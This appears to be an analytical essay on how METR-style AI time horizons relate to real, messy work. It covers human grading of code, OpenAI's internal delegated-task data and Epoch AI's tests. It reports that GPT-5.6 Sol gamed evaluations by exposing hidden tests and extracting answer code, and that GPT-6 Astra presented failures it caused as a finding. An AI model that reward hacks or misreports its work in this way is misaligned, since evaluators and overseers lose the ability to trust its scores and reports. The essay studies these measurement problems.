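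### Do jobs come apart into tasks?

All these comparisons assume that a job is a set of separate tasks, each with its own length. Some work nearly fits this assumption. Freelancers sell single pieces of work, and firms outsource payroll and translation to people who know little about the business. But the developers in METR's study could split one long issue into several short ones, so a task's length depends partly on who divides the work.

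Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, argues that splitting a job into short steps creates new difficulties. Each step depends on context from the others, and when the result is bad, it is hard to tell which step was at fault. If any job could be split into one-second steps, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which he calls absurd.

Ho uses email as an everyday example. Most emails take well under an hour to write, and by May 2025 the best models had time horizons of around an hour, yet people still wrote their own. Ho went through emails he had received, including a request for feedback and a follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project, and found that an AI usually lacked information, such as what people had said in a meeting or what he himself wanted. Giving a model access to his calendar would be easy, but recording his conversations would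 raise privacy and security problems and require other people to accept it. Such an email would take five minutes to write, but writing it draws on months of shared history.

Economists who study automation have a related worry. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* accepts that tasks are the right place to start, but objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing off whatever AI can do, because once some tasks disappear, the others may expand or change, and new ones may appear. One remaining task can also delay everything else. For example, a client still waits a day for a contract that an AI drafts in seconds if a lawyer needs a day to check it.

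Lists of tasks are still useful. In a model described in the Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over*, the economists Freund and Mann group about 20,000 O*NET tasks into 38 clusters that need similar skills, and treat each job as a mixture of clusters with its own division of time. That is a reasonable way to estimate which workers AI will affect most. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could do a whole job, because a high success rate on each separate task doesn't measure the work of coordinating them.

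### Reweighting a success rate

Suppose, though, that the tasks do separate cleanly. The mixture then affects a success rate as strongly as it affected the horizon in the coding and bookkeeping example. Take another economy with invented numbers. It has three kinds of work, all of it in one-hour tasks, and people spend equal hours on each kind. An AI has a horizon of 8 hours on the first kind, which is well-specified coding, 30 minutes on the second and one minute on the third. With a β of 0.6, the curve that METR fits gives these success rates:

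| Kind of work | Horizon | Doublings above or below one hour | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 hours | +3 | 86% |
| Second | 30 minutes | −1 | 35% |
| Third | 1 minute | −5.9 | 3% |
| Average, equal hours | | | 41% |

Someone who tested only the first kind would expect the AI to complete 86% of the economy's one-hour tasks, when the true figure is 41%.

Weighting the three kinds of work equally overstates coding's share. Software, other remote work and everything else make up closer to 2%, 35% and 63% of the American labor market, and with those weights the average drops to 16%. The horizons are still invented, so 16% is not an estimate of what AI can do. The weights also determine how much progress on each kind of work raises the average. Raising the success rate on coding from 86% to 100% would add about 0.3 percentage points, while doubling the horizon for other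 remote work from 30 minutes to an hour would add five.

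## Do agents do worse on software work that is messy or hard to score?

Among software tasks that take people equally long, agents succeed less often on those with vaguer goals, weaker feedback or human judges. Suites of tidy, easily scored tasks therefore overstate agents' time horizon (the length of task they can complete) even for other software work. It is much harder to establish whether these suites also overstate how fast the horizon is growing, because most tests of messier work are small or new.

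### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder than a test, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score equal to the number of these features it had. The features include scarce resources, an environment that changes on its own, irreversible mistakes, a novel situation, the need to look for information, the lack of any way for the agent to check its own answer, and real-time coordination with others.

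METR's tasks are tidy by this measure. They averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Even within this narrow range, each additional messiness point was associated with a roughly 8% lower success rate among tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group and tracked how successive models performed on each. Agents did worse on the messier group throughout, but they improved at a similar pace on both groups, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one.

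A comparison like this would probably miss growth that was 10 or 20% slower on messier tasks, but it should detect growth that was half as fast, even with a small set of tasks. On the original suite, horizons doubled about every 165 days after 2023, which makes between four and five doublings from early 2023 to early 2025. If the horizon on messier tasks had grown half as fast, it would have fallen behind by a further factor of nearly five in that time. The split also provides no evidence about tasks with 10 or 12 points, because the suite has none.

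Another limit, more important for what follows, is that a program scores every task in the suite, even though automatic scoring was one of the things Kwa and colleagues wanted to account for. The messier tasks are messier in other respects, so comparing them with the tidier ones can't show how agents perform when success is a matter of opinion.

The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs, 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which give some idea of why agents do worse on messy tasks. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only 2. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because o1 had solved many of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones. But they fit the researchers' impression that models had become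 much better at recovering from mistakes, while still struggling where there was no clear feedback or where they had to seek out relevant information themselves. Agents can only recover from errors they notice, and a badly chosen experiment can run without the crash or failed test that would reveal a mistake in a tidy programming task.

### Real issues with the mess filtered out

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real issues from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib, so it may seem a good test of messier work. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to AI developers' reported scores on the benchmark. The horizon again grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite.

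This is weak evidence that agents are improving faster on messy work. SWE-bench Verified includes only issues that were well specified and that a program could check, which excludes much of the mess. The faster growth may also come from how the task times were estimated. Software developers estimated, rather than measured, how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and chose one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. About nine in ten tasks fell into the two shorter bands.

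METR's contractors, who were new to the projects, took longer than the estimates, and the gap was largest on the easiest tasks. Using the estimates therefore shortens the time horizons of weak models, which can do only the easy tasks, more than those of strong models, and makes the line between them too steep.

METR's own code shows how strong this effect can be. Besides the issue that took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, an easier one took them 5 minutes and 81. If an AI's horizon moved from the easier issue to the harder one, it would double twice when measured in the maintainer's time but grow by 40%, about half a doubling, in the contractors' time. The same improvement would therefore look four times as fast in the maintainer's time. Two issues are too few to generalize from, but the direction matches what METR saw on SWE-bench Verified.

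The range of task lengths may have contributed too. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks take between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. If the same is true of this benchmark, models passed through several doublings in task length without having to improve much. Neither explanation is proven, and together they could more than account for the difference. A different set of tasks, with human times from a different source, was enough to halve the doubling time even on well-specified, automatically scored programming. A gap of similar size between tidy and messy work would therefore need careful checking before anyone could attribute it to messiness.

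### When a person grades the code

A programmer on a shared project usually finishes a task by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and either merges or sends back. Maintainers reject changes that work and pass the tests but are hard to read, have no tests of their own, or will cause trouble later.

METR's earliest comparison with this standard, in its March 2025 paper, covered only five issues from its own code. Three models (GPT-4o, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted them, and the maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor repairs before merging, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. The agents did worse than the maintainers' own times predicted, but about as well as METR's fitted curves predicted from the contractors'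 times. Human grading therefore produced no obvious extra penalty, although five issues were too few to reveal anything but a very large one.

A larger METR test in August 2025 did find a penalty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks that the developers of two large open-source repositories had already completed. It passed the developers' tests about 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers read its code and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it was. Even the solutions that passed typically had too few tests of their own, along with missing documentation, formatting errors or poor code. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing solution up to standard, about a third of the time a developer took to do the whole task.

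The agent scored zero on whether its work could be merged, but measured by the labor left over, it had done a good deal of the job whenever its code passed the tests in the same run. The remaining labor is probably closer to what a working programmer would care about, though someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about whether the work can be merged. Scoring only whole-task success gives an agent that stops just short of the standard the same score as one that achieves nothing. Human-graded success rates therefore understate the economic value of the work, at least when a competent person is there to finish it.

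In March 2026 METR followed this up using SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Because maintainers are inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of those, and METR expressed the agents' results as a proportion of that figure. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected solutions because the code failed to do its main job, broke something elsewhere, or was of poor quality.

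METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a pull request after reading the reviewers' comments. Better instructions might also have helped, since a prompt that mentions only the tests gives no reason to write documentation. The gap may therefore not be a fixed limit on the models, but the automatic score is still a poor measure of finished work.

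What would such a gap do to a horizon? Suppose maintainers merge the same share, c, of passing solutions at every task length. An agent then reaches a 50% merge rate only where its pass rate is 0.5/c. Putting that pass rate into METR's curve shows how much shorter the merge horizon is:

doublings lost = −ln(2c − 1) / β

With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the loss rises steeply as c approaches one half.

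| Share of passing solutions that maintainers merge | Pass rate needed for a 50% merge rate | Merge horizon compared with the automatic one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 1.3 times shorter |
| 75% | 67% | 2.2 times shorter |
| 60% | 83% | 6.4 times shorter |
| 50% | 100% | no merge horizon |

If maintainers reject half of the passing solutions, even an agent that passes every test cannot exceed a 50% merge rate. Maintainers presumably reject fewer of the simplest fixes, so a merge horizon would still exist, though it would be very short. The table also shows why a human-graded horizon could grow at a very different rate from an automatic one. If c stays at 75%, the two horizons grow equally fast. If c rises from 60% to 75%, the merge horizon gains an extra one and a half doublings, and it loses the same number if c falls from 75% to 60%.

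Automatic scores also mislead when agents reward hack. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR notes that its prompts may also affect how often models cheat.

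Someone who reads the code will often notice when a model has exploited a loophole, but a scoring program has only the safeguards its author thought of. Exploited loopholes therefore inflate automatic scores. If newer models are better at finding loopholes, and METR's reviewers don't become better at spotting them, these scores will also rise faster than the ability to do the work.

### Tasks that call for judgment

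By late 2026 METR had begun to qualify its claims by whether a program could check the work. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest with a clear target, which is to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

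The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment directly by having models design evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and finding tasks that measure it. Some flaws appear only when someone runs the evaluation on several models, so even an expert's grade of the design is partly a prediction.

According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also says that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These statements are a little hard to reconcile, but the bar may be somewhat below real usefulness, or METR's staff may not consider borderline work useful. Either way, the models improved over the year but remained well short of a good researcher.

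The models also fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. Project length or complexity doesn't easily explain this result, since judging an argument requires neither a code base nor weeks of work. The models presumably struggled with the judgment itself. Human completion time is a poor measure of that difficulty, because a philosopher with years of training may need only a few minutes to see that an argument fails.

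Epoch AI has tested a related ability with a benchmark called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen) answers its title question with "no", based on the benchmark's early results. Models do very well on the parts of AI research that have a metric to improve, but they are weak at deciding which metric is worth improving.

### A constant penalty, or slower growth?

This evidence may mean that mess and human judgment shorten horizons by a fixed factor, as in the coding and bookkeeping example, without changing their growth rate. It may instead mean that horizons grow more slowly wherever feedback is slow or unclear.

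A constant penalty on untidy tasks and slower progress on them can look identical at any single date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent's horizon is 16 hours on tidy tasks and one hour on untidy ones, and that the tidy horizon doubles every four months. If the penalty is constant, the untidy horizon reaches 64 hours after two years. If the untidy horizon doubles only every eight months, it reaches 8 hours, and the gap grows from a factor of 16 to a factor of 128. A forecaster who assumes the wrong one will make a larger error each year. Telling the two apart takes repeated measurements on the same untidy tasks, because poor performance on a judgment task today is consistent with both.

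The best repeated measurement supporting a constant penalty compares more and less messy tasks across several generations of models, and it finds that performance grew at similar rates on both. This is good evidence about moderately messy programming with automatic scoring, but the data end in early 2025. Training has since come to use much more reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, so the growth rates may no longer be similar.

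A newer estimate points the same way. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites an estimate that AI's "experimental research taste", meaning its ability to direct research for itself, has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If that is right, at least one kind of research judgment is improving about as fast as the automatic horizon, though the two rates are comparable only if taste and task length are measured in comparable units. In Hall and Myers's own test, in political science, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both tasks require taste, so a trend in one may be a poor guide to the other.

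The argument that agents are improving more slowly on hard-to-score work rests on reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to tell whether the choice was good. If reinforcement learning caused the recent acceleration, work it can't reach should have accelerated less. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Skills that models learn on checkable problems may carry over to other work, and companies can use people or other models as graders where no program will do. How far the gains carry over is disputed.

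The only trend data from human grading comes from METR's 2026 review, in which the maintainers' merge rate rose more slowly than the automatic score, by almost ten percentage points a year. METR considered this result only suggestive. It is also weaker evidence of slower progress than it looks, because the merge rate would rise by fewer percentage points even if maintainers accepted a constant share of passing solutions. For example, if an agent's pass rate rises from 40% to 70% and maintainers merge half of the passing solutions at both dates, the merge rate rises from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points instead of 30. Showing that agents are falling behind would require a decline in the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept, on tasks of the same length.

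Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses AI companies' records of real internal work, rather than tests, to argue that growth is slower. For tests of judgment tasks, the only trend data are METR's two grades for evaluation design, about a year apart. The grades show some progress, but they can't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how much better "borderline above the bar" is than "clearly below" it, or how many doublings of the automatic horizon that improvement would have taken.

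Current evidence favors the constant penalty for programming tasks that are somewhat messier than those in METR's suite but still have a checkable result. For research judgment, there is too little data to support either reading, though the training argument gives some reason to expect slower growth. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that graders are inconsistent. In METR's review of SWE-bench solutions, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code that their own projects had already accepted. To detect a moderate difference in growth, a researcher would therefore need many judged tasks, several generations of models and a fresh set of human submissions each time.

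## Do the suites predict how agents perform on real research work?

METR's tasks should represent research engineering better than any other occupation. RE-Bench imitates it directly, and most of the other tasks require the kind of programming that research engineers spend much of their time on. If the suite's time horizons don't apply to this work, they are unlikely to apply to accounting or law. Outsiders have been able to check whether they apply to research engineering since the autumn of 2026, because OpenAI now publishes how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them, and Google has begun to release similar data.

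On those tasks, agents succeed far less often than METR's horizons would predict. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the agents themselves and how much from differences in how the two organizations count hours and successes.

### What OpenAI counted

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents performed on tasks that members of the company's research organization chose to delegate to them in ordinary use. An agentic classifier (an AI system that can investigate a session over several steps) judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human completion time. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably favors the agents, because the remaining tasks are more likely to be tidy ones with a clear result.

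From January to July, the agents' success rates generally rose across several bands of task length, but people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI nonetheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an intern can have plenty of help, so the announcement doesn't imply a horizon of a few days.

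OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on November 18, used an updated method and included success rates without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

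The kind of task affected success much more than a doubling of its length did. Between August 1 and October 18, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). If both kinds of task are about equally long and β is 0.6, that difference is equivalent to four doublings of task length, so the horizon for watching training runs is about 16 times the horizon for inference code. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, presents the lower figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the other 75% would include tasks that an agent finished after someone stepped in.

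Inference code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, and a mistake can interrupt a service that people are using. But it is still programming, and a program can measure its speed. METR's suite includes a similar eight-hour task, which involves speeding up a trade-simulation tool with custom GPU code. Since the suite covers this field, the weak result probably comes from the unfamiliar context and higher standards of real work.

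### Putting the two on one scale

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's percentages gives a time horizon. This calculation places each band at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter and 5.7 hours for the longer. In October the odds of success were 0.85 to one in the shorter band and 0.54 to one in the longer, so doubling task length multiplied the odds by 0.63, and β was 0.46. The curve then crosses 50% success at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes.

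For comparison, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, opens with this example. The table adds two later models, and its rows for METR's tasks use an assumed β of 0.6.

| | 50% horizon | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on delegated tasks, October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 46% | 35% | 16 minutes |
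| Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | 4.8 hours | 61% | 47% | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks | about 12 hours | 78% | 66% | 2.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks | about 40 hours | 91% | 84% | 8 hours |

The last row is the closest match to what OpenAI's researchers were presumably using by October, but it is also the least certain, because it comes from the press account of working-week tasks and the human times for such long tasks are estimates. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, and extending Opus 4.5's horizon at that rate for 11 months also gives 40 hours, so the figure is at least consistent with the trend.

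The estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon is much more reliable, since it lies well within the range the suite can measure. On METR's curve, that model should complete 61% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Almost a year after its release, agents that were presumably much stronger were completing 46% for OpenAI's researchers.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times?

Naam compares horizons at 80% success, where the gap is larger. METR had not published a horizon for every model that OpenAI and Google were using, so he inferred the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. When he used the best models available on September 1 instead of each company's own, he got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an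 influential forecast of rapid AI progress, gave ratios of 111 and 114.

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two of Naam's own ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that METR's curve gives from OpenAI's two bands. Naam took the Google data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model released in the autumn of 2026. The low Google figure is consistent with the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concludes that Google's AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end and that people remain involved even where AI automates some components.

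The ratios are much smaller with horizons that METR measured directly. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's horizon is about five times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is about 12 times. These ratios probably understate the gap, because both models are older than the agents in OpenAI's October data. GPT-6 Astra's reported working week gives a ratio of 40, which is within Naam's range. His figure is therefore plausible for current models, but it depends on horizons longer than METR can measure reliably. At 50% success, the three ratios are only about 2, 5 and 18.

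The index adds its own error, because an overall score can misstate a model's software ability and METR's tasks are mostly software. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, which Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software. The overall score therefore overstates Astra's software ability and understates Fable's. Scores also change over time, and a month later Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam's conversion from scores to horizons would have to be exponential to match METR's trend. If it is, an error of two or three points could change a ratio considerably.

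### Is the gap widening?

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's two bands support his view at 80% success but much less at 50%. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would grow 3.8-fold in the seven months from March to October. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, or doubled about every five months. Its 80% horizon, calculated the same way, grew from 13 minutes to 16.

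The difference arises because the curve became flatter. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones, so β fell from 0.69 to 0.46. On a flatter curve, the 80% point lies further below the 50% point. But agents' success rates were well below 80% in both bands, so the 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of about 15 minutes, and small errors in β change them a great deal. Errors in estimating human times can also flatten a curve, because they put some short tasks among the long ones and some long tasks among the short ones.

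Holding β at 0.6 in both months avoids the extrapolation. The rise from 23% to 46% then corresponds to a doubling every 4.0 months, and the rise from 13% to 35% to a doubling every 3.3 months. METR's figure of 3.6 months falls between the two, so on tasks of a few hours, OpenAI's agents improved about as fast as METR's trend predicts. The evidence for a widening gap concerns high reliability on short tasks, which results from two bands of long tasks can't confirm or rule out.

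### Whose hours?

METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR uses the time taken by contractors who have never seen the project. OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would take. If that person is a researcher who knows the code, one of METR's contractors would need much longer for the same task. In METR's test on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

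Multiplying OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours by that factor gives 11 to 40 contractor-hours, and the upper end would close the gap with GPT-6 Astra. At 80%, Naam's 12 minutes would become one to 3.6 hours, and METR's horizon would still be two to eight times longer. The factor comes from a handful of issues, and OpenAI's estimates may assume less familiarity than the factor does. Still, the factor is large enough to account for most of Naam's ratio even if agents perform no worse at OpenAI than at METR.

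### Choosing what to delegate

Researchers don't choose which tasks to delegate at random, which could raise or lower the agents' success rate. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make agents look better than they are. But a failed attempt takes little of a researcher's time, so they may also give agents tasks the agents are unlikely to complete. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that growth by the value of the agents' usage at list prices. With use growing so fast, the mix of tasks delegated in October almost certainly differs from the mix in March.

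OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks people delegate may explain part of the improvement. For example, if 10% of all tasks shifted from inference code to watching training runs, the average success rate would rise by more than five percentage points even if no model improved. Explaining the whole 23-point rise this way would take a shift of over 40% of tasks. That seems unlikely, and OpenAI's September report found a change in the opposite direction, toward higher-level and longer tasks.

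Anthropic's published measure avoids part of this problem because it covers all of the company's AI research and development, including work that nobody delegated. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This is a looser standard than unassisted success, and the 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%. The total gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

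### Impossible tasks and other objections

Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections to his comparison: the index may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The last objection is strong at 80% success. METR had human baselines for all but 21 tasks in its original suite, so few of those tasks can have been impossible. But a researcher may ask an agent to get an unworkable method to work, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds at only 1 − u of them, so there is no 80% horizon once u exceeds 20%. Dividing OpenAI's success rates by 1 − u gives the agents' success rates on the possible tasks.

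| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes |
| 15% | 65 minutes to 3.5 hours | 17 to 34 minutes |
| 25% | 80 minutes to 4.8 hours | 22 to 58 minutes |

The shares of impossible tasks are invented, and the calculation assumes that they are the same at both task lengths and in both months. Even so, allowing for a modest number of impossible tasks would raise the October 80% horizon several-fold and remove much of the apparent stagnation. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would still be about one hour, compared with eight hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's curve.

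Naam can't test the objection about Anthropic because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He criticizes Anthropic for this and for redacting the most compelling evidence from an outside assessment by METR. The published part of that assessment gives the objection some support. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Google, as noted, found no significant acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show how often agents succeed at delegated work.

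A further objection is that "unassisted" is too strict a standard. METR uses the same standard, so it doesn't obviously bias the comparison. But METR's agents start with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may type a short request and fill in the details later, which OpenAI's measure would count as an intervention even if the agent did all the work. Counting only unassisted successes also leaves out most of the value of an agent that needs a little help. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave people eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. That is a large gain, though neither group handed the task over completely.

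### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents still lack research judgment, and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Usage records are a poor way to examine judgment. Epoch AI tested it more directly by grading models on tasks from its own work.

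*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each score was the share of a rubric that the work met. The rubric was set at the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or asked for revisions.

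Models may have earned much of that 65% on the easier items. For example, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A scoring program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a write-up would have missed the mistake. Models did better on coding and data analysis, which fits their weak results on METR's judgment tasks.

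Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch had partly automated it. Removing tasks that models can do makes a test harder, but the effect here is small, because restoring the chart as a twelfth task with a perfect score would raise an average of 65% to only 68%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six recent models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI. This gap is a problem for Naam's method, which would infer about the same horizon for both. It also gives some support to the idea that OpenAI's internal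 figures understate what the best available model can do.

If success required meeting the standard expected of an employee, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would both score zero, even though Fable's work leaves people about half as many faults to fix as Astra's does.

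## Does human completion time measure difficulty outside software?

The comparison with OpenAI's data covered only one kind of work. Applying time horizons to nursing, bookkeeping or video editing requires the further assumption that the time people spend on a task in that field is a good predictor of how difficult it will be for an AI. METR examined this assumption in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) by applying its method to nine existing benchmarks, many of them outside software engineering.

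METR's formula comes from item response theory, which test designers use to model the chance of a right answer as depending on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Test designers estimate both from the results, but METR keeps the equation and replaces the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human completion time. For this to work within a domain, tasks that take people longer must be harder for AI, and each doubling of human time must add about the same amount of difficulty. Tasks of equal length must also be similar enough in difficulty that length helps predict whether an AI will succeed. Tasks of equal length in different domains can differ in difficulty, because an AI gets a shorter time horizon in domains that are harder for it.

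When human time predicts difficulty poorly, β is close to zero and the horizon loses its meaning. An agent that completes 70% of one-minute tasks has a horizon of under three minutes if β is 0.6, about ten minutes if β is 0.25, and nearly six hours if β is 0.1. METR therefore set a cutoff at 0.25, where doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models fell below the cutoff.

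### Why longer tasks might be harder

Longer tasks usually have more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task's length as the number of decisions or actions it needs in sequence, and distinguishes this from human time. If every step takes people about equally long, the two measures are roughly proportional. An agent that gets each one-minute step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete 69 steps in a row about half the time. Its 50% time horizon would therefore be about 69 minutes, and it would complete about a quarter of 138-minute tasks. Halving its error rate to 0.5% per step would double its horizon.

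Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model explained METR's original data well. Each agent seemed to have a constant chance of failing per minute of human time, which makes its 50% horizon its half-life. However, a constant rate puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord later concluded that the failure rate instead falls during a task. Agents therefore do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

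Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve can't establish this either. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. If an agent's half-life is ten minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, it succeeds on 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute tasks. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to drop sharply after the first 100 minutes because nearly all the agent's successes at those lengths are on easy tasks.

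Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the explanations, because an agent tends to get the same result each time if the task itself is easy or hard for it. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at METR's tasks, every attempt had the same result. If human time fully determined an agent's chance of success, this would have happened in only about 60% of them. So even in software, much of what makes a task hard for a particular AI is unrelated to how long the task takes a human.

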